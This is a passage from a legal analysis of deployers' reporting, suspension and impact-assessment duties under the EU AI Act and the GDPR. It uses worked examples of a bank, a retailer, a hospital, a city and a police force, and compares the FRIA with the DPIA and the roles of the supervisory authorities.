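On a literal reading, Article 26(5) requires deployers to report only risks that arise when the system is used according to its instructions. If a bank's loan officers ignore the instructions and treat every score as final, the bank must correct their conduct under Article 26(1) but need not report the resulting risk. If staff at many banks make the same predictable mistake, the system could present a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1), which covers foreseeable conditions of use, without any deployer having to tell the authority.

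Article 26(5) makes no exception for cases where suspension is expensive. The bank would have to send applications back to its loan officers, so it needs enough trained staff to process them. The article does not specify whether a problem at one branch means the bank must stop using the system everywhere. The phrase "the use of that system" suggests that it must, although a bank could argue that shutting the system down at the affected branch ends the unacceptable use. The article also does not describe how use may resume.

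If a financial institution complies with the governance rules of financial services law, the AI Act treats its duty to monitor the system as fulfilled. The rule mentions only monitoring, so an institution should assume that it still has to suspend use of the system and make the required notifications. Law enforcement authorities do not have to hand over sensitive operational data when they notify.

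### Whether the duty can arise before first use

A deployer may find an unacceptable risk before it starts using the system, for instance while preparing its fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 26(5) does not expressly cover this situation.

One argument for limiting the duty to systems in use is that Article 26(5) requires deployers to "suspend" use, which they can do only after use has begun. The surrounding sentences concern monitoring and serious incidents, which also suggests a system in use. The legislature usually made it clear when it wanted deployers to act earlier, and Article 26(5) has no such wording. By contrast, Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers "before putting into service or using" a system, and Article 26(8) covers systems that public authorities "envisage using". Article 23(2) similarly requires importers to warn the authorities about a system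 presenting a risk before they sell it.

The Act does not reserve the word "deployer" for organisations that have already started using an AI system, since Article 27(1) requires "deployers" to carry out an assessment "prior to deploying". This counts against the narrower reading, which draws support from the definition of a deployer as someone "using" an AI system and from Article 60's separate mention of "prospective deployers".

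On the other hand, the test in Article 26(5) is whether use "may result" in a system presenting a risk, which is forward-looking. Regulation 2019/1020 defines a product presenting a risk by its potential to do harm, and expressly takes putting into service and installation into account. The purpose of the duty also supports an early warning, because if a bank finds before launch that a scoring system discriminates, other lenders may already be using it.

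The wider reading seems better. Suspending use is only one of the deployer's two duties, and an organisation with nothing to suspend can still send a warning. But the contrast with Articles 26(7) and 26(8) is a serious objection, and no court has decided the point.

The dispute makes little difference to an organisation that wants to go ahead. If a bank has reason to expect an unacceptable risk the evening before launch, it has the same reason the next morning, when Article 26(5) plainly applies, so on either reading it cannot keep using the system. The readings differ if the bank abandons the system before launch, because on the narrow reading it does not have to tell anyone what it found.

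Article 27(3) might fill part of that gap, since it requires notification once a deployer has performed the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and makes no exception for systems the deployer then rejects. However, Article 27(2) ties the obligation to first use, and a rejected system is never used. An employer outside Article 27 would have no FRIA to send.

### Serious incidents

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in Article 3(49):

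- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The most detailed interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The Commission published it on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, and several lists in the draft have blanks.

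The draft's examples of indirect harm involve a person acting on a wrong output. A doctor may misdiagnose a patient after an AI system misreads a scan, or a lender may refuse a loan because a scoring system wrongly flags the applicant as unreliable. The incident counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. The draft leaves out harm from users' wrong and unexpected use of the system.

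A single wrongful loan refusal would not be reportable as a fundamental rights incident. The European Commission wants reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", and gives the example of a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. It reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action.

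Article 3(49)(c) does not mention scale and, unlike the other three points, does not use the word "serious". Some filter makes sense, but scale is a poor measure of how badly one person was harmed. If police detain an innocent person for a week after a false face match, the infringement may be grave without being large in scale. A deployer that follows the draft guidance would not report it unless it also caused another listed harm. The final guidance could avoid this by counting severity as an alternative to scale.

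A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Under the Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. The provider must then file its own report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement is, broadly, unlawful conduct that harms collective interests across several Member States. A provider that does not yet know enough can send an incomplete first report.

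If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer with the necessary changes. The draft considers a provider out of reach if it does not answer within 24 hours. A bank whose supplier has gone bankrupt might then have to investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action itself. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Switching the system off before telling them should be acceptable, but overwriting its logs or installing a new version of the model might not be.

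In Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the 15-day limit runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. "The deployer" here probably means one that has taken over the provider's duties. If it meant every deployer, a provider that heard from its customer on day ten would have only five days left to report. The draft guidance describes the period as starting when the provider becomes aware.

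Other EU laws already require many organisations to report incidents. Where such a law imposes equivalent reporting duties for an Annex III system, Article 73(9) limits reports under the AI Act to incidents involving fundamental rights. The draft applies this limit to financial entities under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers their IT failures. On that view, a bank would report a major crash of its lending platform under the financial rules. It would report under the AI Act if a model that used postcodes systematically refused applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods.

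The draft treats power, water and traffic systems in the same way, because operators already report disruptions under EU security laws. For example, if an AI system cuts power to low-income areas first, the AI Act report would concern discrimination. The two-day deadline for reporting disruptions to critical infrastructure would therefore rarely apply to the AI systems that Annex III lists for critical infrastructure. It would apply mainly when another high-risk system causes the disruption.

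### Biometric identification

Police may use live remote biometric identification in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and only if national law provides for it. Under Article 5(3), they need authorisation for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case they can start without it, but must apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

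The police must also notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use, leaving out sensitive operational data. Under this rule, neither authority gives permission for the use. The police must complete a FRIA and register the system beforehand. Urgency can excuse late registration, but Article 5(2) has no similar exception for the FRIA.

Article 5's original bans and conditions have applied since February 2025, but Article 27 does not apply until December 2027. A police force that uses live identification today therefore seems to need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before other deployers have to do one, and without the Commission's final template.

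Under Article 26(10), the police must request authorisation for a targeted search of recorded footage either beforehand or without undue delay and within 48 hours. Deployers must also send annual reports on their use of the biometric systems that run these searches to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. One report may cover several deployments.

The duty to report annually falls on "deployers" and is not expressly limited to the police. A football club that uses ceiling cameras to identify fans after an incident is also a deployer. The rest of the provision concerns criminal investigations and police files, so the legislature probably had the police in mind, but the club cannot be sure. It would be sensible for the club to ask the authority whether the duty applies to it before its first year of use ends.

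### When an authority must approve first

Article 46 covers exceptional situations in which waiting for a conformity assessment could do more harm than using a system without one. A market surveillance authority may authorise a specific high-risk system for a limited period in its own country on grounds of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The applicant must give reasons for the request.

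The authority can agree only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must therefore form its own view on matters the provider would otherwise judge, including whether the residual risk is acceptable. It must inform the Commission and the other Member States, which have 15 calendar days to object.

In an urgent case, law enforcement and civil protection authorities may start using a high-risk AI system before the market surveillance authority authorises it. During a flood, for example, a civil protection authority could start using a system that ranks emergency calls if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. It must request authorisation without undue delay, during or after the use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, the civil protection authority must stop using the system and discard all its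 outputs. Article 46 does not apply to products under Section A of Annex I, which have their own exceptions in product law.

Article 60 covers tests in real-world conditions before a provider markets a system or puts it into service. The provider must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority and wait for approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six after notifying the authority.

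Participants must normally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Law enforcement tests do not need consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must not harm the people concerned.

A bank that pilots a finished scoring system at one branch has to complete a FRIA, but under the AI Act it needs neither the authority's approval nor the applicants' consent. The software company needs both to test an unfinished version at the same branch. This difference is easier to defend if the finished product's conformity assessment was thorough, but the software company carries out that assessment itself.

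### A bank with a low remaining risk

Suppose the bank has improved its model and its review procedure, and now wrongly refuses 1 per cent of applicants in each group. The bank rates the remaining risk as low.

The deployer must still send the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to the market surveillance authority, because the system is for credit scoring. It can launch the system without waiting for an answer. It has no reason to suspend the system and no incident to report.

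A year later, the wrongful refusal rate in group B, the smaller group, has risen to 9 per cent. The bank would now wrongly refuse 360 of the group's 4,000 applicants a year, up from 40. The bank must update the FRIA, and the increase probably gives it reason to think that the system presents an unacceptable risk. If so, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authority. If the pattern amounts to unlawful discrimination, it may also be a serious incident, depending on whether 360 people count as "large scale", for which the draft gives no number. The bank would do best to treat it as a serious incident, since it has to contact the same authority anyway.

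### A private employer with a high remaining risk

Suppose a retail chain tests its CV-screening tool on last year's applications, and the tool labels 10 per cent of suitable men and 25 per cent of suitable women "low fit". After recruiters review the results, the figures fall to 8 and 16 per cent. The retailer records the remaining risk of discrimination as high.

As an ordinary private company, the retailer does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), so it has no results to send. It must still decide whether the risk goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. Equality law makes it difficult to defend a tool that rejects suitable women twice as often as suitable men, especially if a better tool is available. If the retailer has reason to think the risk is unacceptable, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority.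 If it concludes that the risk is high but acceptable, for example because its recruiters rejected suitable women even more often without the tool, the AI Act does not require it to notify the authority. Data protection law may separately require it to consult the data protection authority.

The retailer's own judgement therefore determines whether anyone outside the company will review it. A city council using the same tool would have to submit its fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority, however small the risk.

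The incident rules may expose the retailer's problem once the tool is in use. The draft guidance lists, as a reportable infringement, a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. But a rejected candidate sees only her own rejection, so the retailer would have to look for the pattern across candidates.

### A public hospital with an AI medical device

A public hospital that buys software to look for tumours in scans does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) if the software is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Article 27 covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), meaning those in Annex III, and this software falls under Article 6(1). The hospital would need a FRIA if the software also had an Annex III use, such as triaging emergency patients.

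From August 2028, if the hospital has reason to think that the tumour software presents an unacceptable risk, it must suspend the software and inform the authority. The Commission's power under Article 2(13) to limit duties for regulated products does not extend to this obligation, because the power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, and the hospital's duty is in Article 26.

It is harder to determine when a deployer must notify the authority of an incident. Suppose the software misses a tumour, a doctor relies on it and the patient becomes seriously ill. Article 73(10) of the AI Act requires the provider of a medical device to report only infringements of fundamental rights, since medical device law has its own procedure for injuries. Article 26(5) does not limit the hospital's duty in this way. Read literally, it requires the hospital to inform both the provider and the market surveillance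 authority.

A court might apply the same limit to the hospital and the manufacturer, because it would be strange if the hospital had to report under the AI Act what the manufacturer does not have to. The draft guidance does not cover this point. Until the Commission clarifies it, the hospital should tell the provider at once, follow the national procedure for medical devices, and send the market surveillance authority a copy.

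### A city that reuses another city's assessment

Article 27(2) allows a deployer to rely on "previously conducted" assessments in similar cases. It does not require the deployer to have conducted them itself, so a city that wants to use an AI system to check housing benefit claims can probably rely on a neighbouring city's FRIA for the same product.

Using similar software does not make the cases similar. The neighbouring town may have two caseworkers check every rejection, while this city has one. More of the city's claimants may speak another language or lack regular payslips. The city could reasonably reuse the analysis of the product's known errors, but it has to describe its own procedures, claimants, human oversight and complaint arrangements so that it does not rely on safeguards that only the neighbouring town has.

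A city that relies on a neighbour's earlier assessment should still complete the template in its own name, attach or refer to the borrowed parts, and send it to the market surveillance authority. The city could argue that it has nothing to notify, because Article 27(3) applies once a deployer has performed an assessment and it has only relied on an old one. This argument is weak. Article 27(2) lets a deployer save work, but nothing in it suggests that the authority should not hear about a new use. The neighbour's form describes a different deployer and, if the neighbour is in another country, went to that country's authority.

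As a public authority, the city must also register its use of the system in the EU database under Article 49(3) before it starts using the system. If it finds that the provider has not registered the system, Article 26(8) forbids the city to use it, even if the borrowed assessment is good.

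## Consulting the data protection authority when high risk remains

The retail chain with the CV-screening tool could record a high risk of discrimination and judge it acceptable without having to tell the market surveillance authority. It would still have to consult the data protection authority before processing personal data, because Article 36 of the GDPR requires this when an organisation's own assessment shows that a high risk will remain. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, residual risk does not trigger contact with an authority before launch.

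The GDPR places this duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The retailer and the bank are controllers of their applicants' data as well as deployers of an AI system. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so neither can wait until December 2027, and the AI Act's exemption for older systems does not cover this duty.

### When a DPIA is necessary

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) if processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It names three cases in particular:

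- The controller evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means, including profiling, and bases decisions on the results that have legal or similarly significant effects.
- It processes sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, or criminal records on a large scale.
- It systematically monitors a publicly accessible area on a large scale.

Loan scoring falls under the first case. That case also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so the bank cannot avoid a DPIA by having an officer review every refusal. The football club's ceiling cameras probably fall under the second and third cases.

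A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses to the people concerned, and set out measures against those risks. The controller must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and the views of the people affected, where appropriate. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires a deployer to use the information in the provider's instructions when carrying out the DPIA.

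The necessity test goes further than anything in the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) asks for evidence that the processing works and is the least intrusive option, such as a report of how well the alternatives performed. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the national data protection authorities.) The bank may leave its old procedure out of the FRIA, but would find it hard to justify omitting it from the DPIA.

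### From inherent risk to a recorded decision

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) sets out the assessment as a series of tables. The controller first lists the risks that exist even if everything works as designed, then those that arise from faults, mistakes and attacks. Wrongful loan refusals belong in the first list, because a scoring model makes some errors even when it works as intended, while a leak of applicants' income data belongs in the second. If a bank's DPIA covers only leaks and hacking, it omits wrongful refusals, which are the main risk of the bank's system.

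The controller then rates the likelihood and severity of each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. It may adjust the result for aggravating factors, such as a very large number of affected people or people in a dependent position. A risk of very severe harm can be unacceptable even if the harm is unlikely.

In its explainer, the EDPB calls the result at this stage the inherent risk. Most auditors use that term for the risk before any measures, but the EDPB's inherent risk already takes account of the measures the controller planned from the start. Residual risk is what remains after the controller has added further measures because the first result was too high.

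Suppose the bank sends group B's refusals to a specialist, which reduces the yearly total of wrongful refusals to 480. If the bank had planned the ordinary officer review from the start, the inherent risk was 520 wrongful refusals, and the specialist review reduced it by 8 per cent. If it added both reviews later, the inherent risk was 960, and the reviews halved it. The residual risk is 480 in both cases, so a reader should judge by that level rather than by the size of the reduction.

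Finally, a responsible official records one of four decisions: abandon the processing, consult the authority, approve the processing, or approve it on stated conditions. Under the template, consultation is mainly for a controller that wants to continue but still has high residual risks after taking every measure it could find.

This clarifies an awkward sentence in the GDPR. Article 36(1) requires consultation if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller to mitigate the risk". Read literally, that could cover any processing that would be high-risk without safeguards, and authorities would receive a large share of all DPIAs. Recital 94 supports the narrower reading, because it describes a controller that believes it cannot mitigate the risk by reasonable means, given the available technology and the costs.

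A controller may therefore reject a safeguard as too expensive, but it must consult the data protection authority if the remaining risk is high. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, a provider that rejects a costly measure normally judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The controller still has considerable control over whether it must consult. It explains its own risk scale and acceptance levels in the template, and the EDPB allows any DPIA method. A bank that sets the boundary between "medium" and "high" risk therefore also sets the point at which it must contact the authority.

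No final version of the template seems to have come out by early December. The EDPB adopted the draft for consultation on 10 March 2026 and published it on 14 April, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026). The EDPB (2026) took comments until 9 June. The draft has some errors, such as a consultation option that refers to a section 6.2 that does not exist.

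Once the EDPB finalises the template, national authorities plan to adopt it as their only template or make their own compatible with it. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* confirms that organisations do not have to use it. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, welcomed the common structure but pointed out that the quality of the analysis matters more than the form.

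### What the authority can do

A controller that consults the authority must send it the DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, the planned safeguards and any other information the authority requests. If the authority believes that the processing would infringe the GDPR, in particular because the controller has not identified or reduced the risk sufficiently, it must give written advice within eight weeks of receiving the request. It can extend this period by six weeks for complex processing, but must tell the controller of the extension within a month of receiving the request. The authority may also suspend these periods while it waits for information it has requested.

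If the bank's request arrives on 1 March 2028, the authority has until 26 April to give its advice, or until 7 June with the extension. Article 36 requires consultation "prior to processing" but does not expressly require the controller to wait for a reply. Waiting is still the only sensible course, because a deadline for advice would have little purpose if the bank could start processing the day after its request.

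The data protection authority's silence does not count as approval, although silence usually does for real-world tests under Article 60 of the AI Act. Recital 94 of the GDPR preserves the authority's power to intervene later. The authority examines whether the processing would break the law, and does not issue a licence. If the risk is high but the processing is lawful, it may have no advice to give.

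The authority can use its ordinary powers under Article 58 during the consultation. It can warn the controller that the planned processing is likely to infringe the GDPR, order changes, or temporarily or permanently restrict the processing, including by banning it. A controller that fails to consult when required risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

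For a loan-scoring system, the authority would probably ask how loan officers use the score. In its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR allows such decisions only under certain conditions. To support its claim that an officer reviews refusals, the bank would need evidence that officers sometimes overrule the model.

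Some public bodies may have to consult even if the remaining risk is low. Article 36(5) of the GDPR allows national law to require consultation or prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including social protection and public health. A city that uses AI to check housing benefit claims should therefore look at its national law as well as its risk rating. When police forces process data to investigate crime, a separate directive imposes a similar duty to consult. The authority then has six weeks to give its advice and can extend this by one month.

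### How the DPIA differs from the FRIA

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any controller, public or private | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to result in a high risk | First use of an Annex III system, except for critical infrastructure |
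| Scope | Effects of the data processing on people's rights and freedoms | Effects of the system's use on anyone's fundamental rights |
| Test | Necessity, proportionality and whether a high risk remains | The deployer's own |
| Recipient | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains, national law requires consultation or the authority asks | The market surveillance authority, whatever the risk |
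| Consequence | Consultation before processing, with a possible ban | Use can begin without a reply |

Much of the content of a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) overlaps, and the European Union used the Digital Omnibus to reduce the duplication. Article 27(4) of the AI Act originally provided that the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the article's requirements. The amended version lets deployers refer in the FRIA to the relevant sections of the DPIA or include parts of it. Article 27(5) now requires the AI Office's template to offer this option where relevant.

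For its FRIA, a bank could reuse the DPIA's description of the lending process, the planned launch date, the frequency of use and many of the risks to applicants. It would still have to add people whose data it does not process, such as an applicant's partner who would have lived in the house, and cover human oversight and its response if a risk materialises. A DPIA may touch on these points, but often only as questions about data. The amendment permits reuse only where the DPIA already meets a FRIA obligation, so a DPIA does not by itself count as a FRIA.

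The Catalan authority's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* shows one way to combine them. Its opening sections describe the project, the data and the AI system for both assessments, and each assessment then has its own part. The DPIA part takes up about 40 of the 64 pages and the FRIA part five, though the assessor has to apply the FRIA tables to each right. The estimate of residual risk is in the DPIA part, under data security, so a bank that filled in only the DPIA part could easily overlook wrongful refusals.

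In its response to the EDPB's consultation, the European Banking Federation, EBF (2026), asked that a DPIA also be allowed to refer to existing documents, including FRIAs, as long as readers can trace the information. This seems reasonable for facts about the system, but it would be less helpful if each assessment referred to the other for the judgement on discrimination and neither contained one.

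Cross-references also create a practical problem, because the market surveillance authority receives the FRIA but may never receive the DPIA. Article 27(4) does not expressly require the bank to attach the DPIA, so the form's section on risk could consist of a reference to a document the authority does not have. The bank should include the relevant DPIA passages in full, with the date of the version it used, since it may later revise the DPIA.

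### The loan example under both laws

In the earlier example, the bank wrongly refuses 1 per cent of applicants in group A and 4 per cent in group B with human review. Suppose it rates the remaining risk of discrimination as high.

Under the AI Act, the bank sends its FRIA results to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the national financial supervisor. Under the GDPR, the bank must reduce the risk, abandon the system or consult the data protection authority. If it consults, the launch may have to wait 14 weeks or longer, even though the financial supervisor has received the same facts and does not have to approve anything.

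The bank's choice of method could determine whether it consults the data protection authority. Discrimination could rate as high on Mantelero's scale, whereas the same facts passed under the FRIAct scoring method. Neither method was designed as a DPIA, but nothing in the EDPB's explainer would prevent the bank from adapting one. The authority could still disagree with the rating later and find that the bank should have consulted it.

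If the bank uses the EDPB's template and chooses consultation because a high risk remains, it records that it could not reduce the risk to "an acceptable level". This does not automatically oblige the bank to suspend the system under Article 26(5) of the AI Act. But a supervisor who found that sentence in the file of a running system would want to know why the bank was still using it, and the bank should write down its answer before launch.

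To measure the error rate in group B, the bank must know who belongs to it. If group B is an ethnic minority, that information is sensitive data. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The bank must restrict access to the data, may not pass them to other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It could therefore tell the software company that the model performs poorly for group B, but could not send the applicants' ethnic data for the company to investigate.

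Article 4a does not require the bank to look for bias. A bank that never measures group B's error rate has less reason to record a high risk than a competitor that does, and the competitor may have to consult the data protection authority as a result. The DPIA's requirement to assess risks should prevent banks from benefiting by not measuring, but only if someone reads the DPIA.

The retailer has no FRIA to send, but it needs a DPIA because it evaluates job applicants automatically and relies on the results. If it records the remaining risk as high, the data protection authority may be the only authority that hears about the tool before the retailer starts using it.

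If the bank brings the rate of wrongful refusals down to 1 per cent in both groups and can justify rating the remaining risk as low, it still sends the FRIA to the market surveillance authority but does not have to consult the data protection authority. The DPIA then stays in the bank's files unless the data protection authority asks for it.

### What figures on prior consultation could reveal

The number of consultations would be a useful measure of how the GDPR rule works only if authorities counted them in the same way and their outcomes were also known. Authorities are concerned about comparable statistics in general. According to the minutes of its March 2026 meeting, the EDPB (2026) adopted an updated questionnaire and list of definitions for collecting figures for 2024 and 2025, and its chair stressed that the figures should be consistent.

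A low number of consultations could mean that the rule is working without the authority having to act, because controllers add safeguards or drop bad projects to avoid a consultation. Controllers may also avoid one by recording a high risk as medium, which has no immediate drawback, whereas recording it as high can delay a launch by months and expose the project to a ban. A low number may also mean that organisations are not carrying out DPIAs at all.

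There is some evidence for the less flattering explanation. Rijo (2026) reports in *DPIA* that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine under Article 35. This is a single case, and a DPIA can be unlawful for reasons other than a wrong rating. The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) describes DPIAs as often minimal, with no public disclosure or participation. CECU campaigns for stricter assessments, but its point about disclosure is relevant because outsiders cannot check unpublished ratings.

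An invented example shows why the number of consultations is not enough to tell whether controllers consult when they should. In each of two countries, controllers complete 10,000 DPIAs a year and the authority receives 30 consultations. In the first country, high risk remains in 30 cases and all 30 controllers consult. In the second, high risk remains in 300 cases, but 270 controllers record it as medium and do not consult.

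Independent reviewers could tell the two countries apart by rechecking a random sample of 200 DPIAs from each that did not lead to a consultation. They should find no unreported high risks in the first country and about five in the second (200 × 270 / 9,970 = 5.4). The chance of finding none in the second country is about 0.4 per cent. This assumes that the reviewers can agree on which risks count as high, which may be the hardest part.

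If many DPIAs score just below the controller's own limit, somebody has probably adjusted the scores. Records of abandoned projects would show how often the rule prevents harm without a consultation. Authorities could also compare later complaints with the original ratings, and publish how many consultations end in no objection, advice, an order to change the processing or a ban.

### Guidance and amendments still to come

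Official guidance on how to apply the two laws together is late. In January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, expected the EDPB and the Commission to issue joint guidelines that year. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. No draft appears to have come out by early December.

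Article 2(7) of the AI Act provides that, apart from two specific exceptions, the Act does not affect the GDPR. Submitting a FRIA is therefore no defence if the bank should have consulted the data protection authority. Wünschelbaum observes in *Without Prejudice to What?* that such clauses prevent conflicts from being resolved in favour of the later and more specific law, but do not explain how both laws apply to the same processing. He suggests reading the newer law's requirements into the GDPR's open terms. On that approach, whether the bank oversees its system properly under the AI Act could affect whether its interest in scoring applicants is legitimate under the GDPR.

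The GDPR may also change. The law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* reports that pending amendments would have the EDPB draw up a common DPIA template and methodology, which the Commission would adopt in an implementing act. The firm warns that the template may then become mandatory. The methodology could matter more than the template, because a common definition of high risk would limit a controller's freedom to choose a risk scale on which it never has to consult the authority. In *EU AI Act*, an overview updated on 28 October 2026, Fazlioglu (2026) still expected further changes to both the GDPR and the AI Act.

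## What the authorities must review and what they may do

Article 27 does not require the market surveillance authority to do anything with the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) that a bank sends it, whether approving it, replying to it or reading it by a certain date. A data protection authority, by contrast, must give written advice within a fixed period if it believes that processing submitted for prior consultation would break the law.

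No provision treats an unanswered FRIA as approved, so the authority can still raise objections with the bank on the day of launch or two years later.

Whether an authority may leave a FRIA unread is less clear. Article 79(2) requires it to evaluate an AI system when it "has sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents an unacceptable risk. Suppose a bank reports in its FRIA that its scoring model wrongly refuses 9 per cent of one group and that it knows no remedy. The authority arguably has sufficient reason as soon as it receives the form. It could answer that it cannot consider a form it has not read, and that Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance requires authorities to choose their checks according to risk. The most sensible reading is probably that an authority may decide which FRIAs to read first but may not leave them all unread, since otherwise the duty to submit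 them would serve little purpose.

The enforcement articles have applied since August 2026, but most deployers do not have to submit a FRIA until December 2027. The table separates the authority's duties from its powers and follows the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces.

| Situation | What the authority must do | What it may do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It receives a FRIA (Article 27) | Nothing specific | Ask questions, demand documents, inspect | None |
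| It receives a serious incident report under Article 73 | Take appropriate measures and inform the Commission | Investigate further | Seven days for the measures |
| It has sufficient reason to think that a system presents an unacceptable risk (Article 79) | Evaluate the system and order correction if it breaks the Act | Choose the corrective action | None for the evaluation, at most 15 working days for the correction |
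| It has sufficient reason to think that a provider wrongly classified a system as not high-risk (Article 80) | Evaluate the classification and order compliance if it was wrong | Check entries in the EU database | The authority sets the period |
| It finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but presents an unacceptable risk (Article 82) | Order measures against the risk | Decide which operator must act | The authority sets the period |
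| A rights body asks for documents (Article 77) | Give access where the body needs them for its work | Ask the provider or deployer for them | Without undue delay |
| Someone complains (Article 85) | Take the complaint into account | Open an investigation | None in the Act |

The seven-day limit applies to reports under Article 73, which normally come from the provider. If a bank warns the authority under Article 26(5) that its system may present an unacceptable risk, the bank must suspend use at once, but the Act sets no deadline for the authority to respond.

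### Which authority is responsible

Each Member State may appoint one or more market surveillance authorities. Article 74 assigns some systems to particular authorities, and the Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 75 to define what the AI Office is responsible for.

| Deployer and system | Responsible authority |
|---|---|
| Bank with a loan-scoring system | The national financial supervisor, unless the Member State names another authority |
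| Bank with recruitment software | The authority named for employment systems |
| City with a system for housing benefit claims | The authority named for public services |
| Police force with face recognition | The data protection authority, or another body that meets the same legal conditions |
| Hospital with tumour-detection software | Normally the authority for medical devices |
| EU agency with any system under the Act | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
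| Company using a system built on its own general-purpose model | The AI Office, with exceptions |

A financial supervisor is responsible only if the bank uses the AI system in direct connection with its financial services. That clearly covers loan scoring, but hiring staff is not a financial service. If the bank is under the euro area's joint banking supervision, the national supervisor should also tell the European Central Bank anything that may matter to it.

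The supervisor's responsibility for the software company is less clear, because the company sells to banks but is not a financial institution. A defect in the scoring model could therefore involve a second authority. The two authorities would have to coordinate, because the bank can change its review procedure but only the company can correct the model for every lender.

For police, border and court systems, Article 74(8) requires the market surveillance authority to be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. A police force might therefore send its FRIA to the authority it has already consulted about data protection. A football club that uses face recognition to find banned fans would deal with the authority its country has named for biometric systems in general.

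The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for two kinds of AI system. The first is a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. This kind excludes systems related to regulated products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The second is a system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

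The AI Office is responsible for a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. Suppose a city buys a benefits system from a company that built both the system and its underlying model. The city sends its FRIA to a national authority, while the AI Office supervises the company. If the FRIA suggests a fault in the model, the national authority can act against the city but must ask the AI Office to deal with the provider. It sends a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

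Incident reports follow separate routes too. The city reports to its national authority, but the company reports to the AI Office, which informs the authority in the company's country. If the city is in Spain and the company in Ireland, the Spanish authority may depend on the city for its first information about the incident.

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the exception for financial institutions as covering systems they use, but the regulation refers to systems they provide. The difference matters when a bank buys a scoring system from a company with its own general-purpose model. Under the regulation's wording, the AI Office would supervise the company and the financial supervisor would supervise the bank.

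### Documents, data and source code

Article 74(12) gives authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, as far as this is relevant and necessary to their task. Where appropriate, the provider must let them examine the material remotely.

The authority can therefore obtain the software company's reasons for accepting the residual risk, even if the bank has never seen them. It can also compare the company's test population with the bank's applicants and check whether the company foresaw a branch where half the applicants belong to group B.

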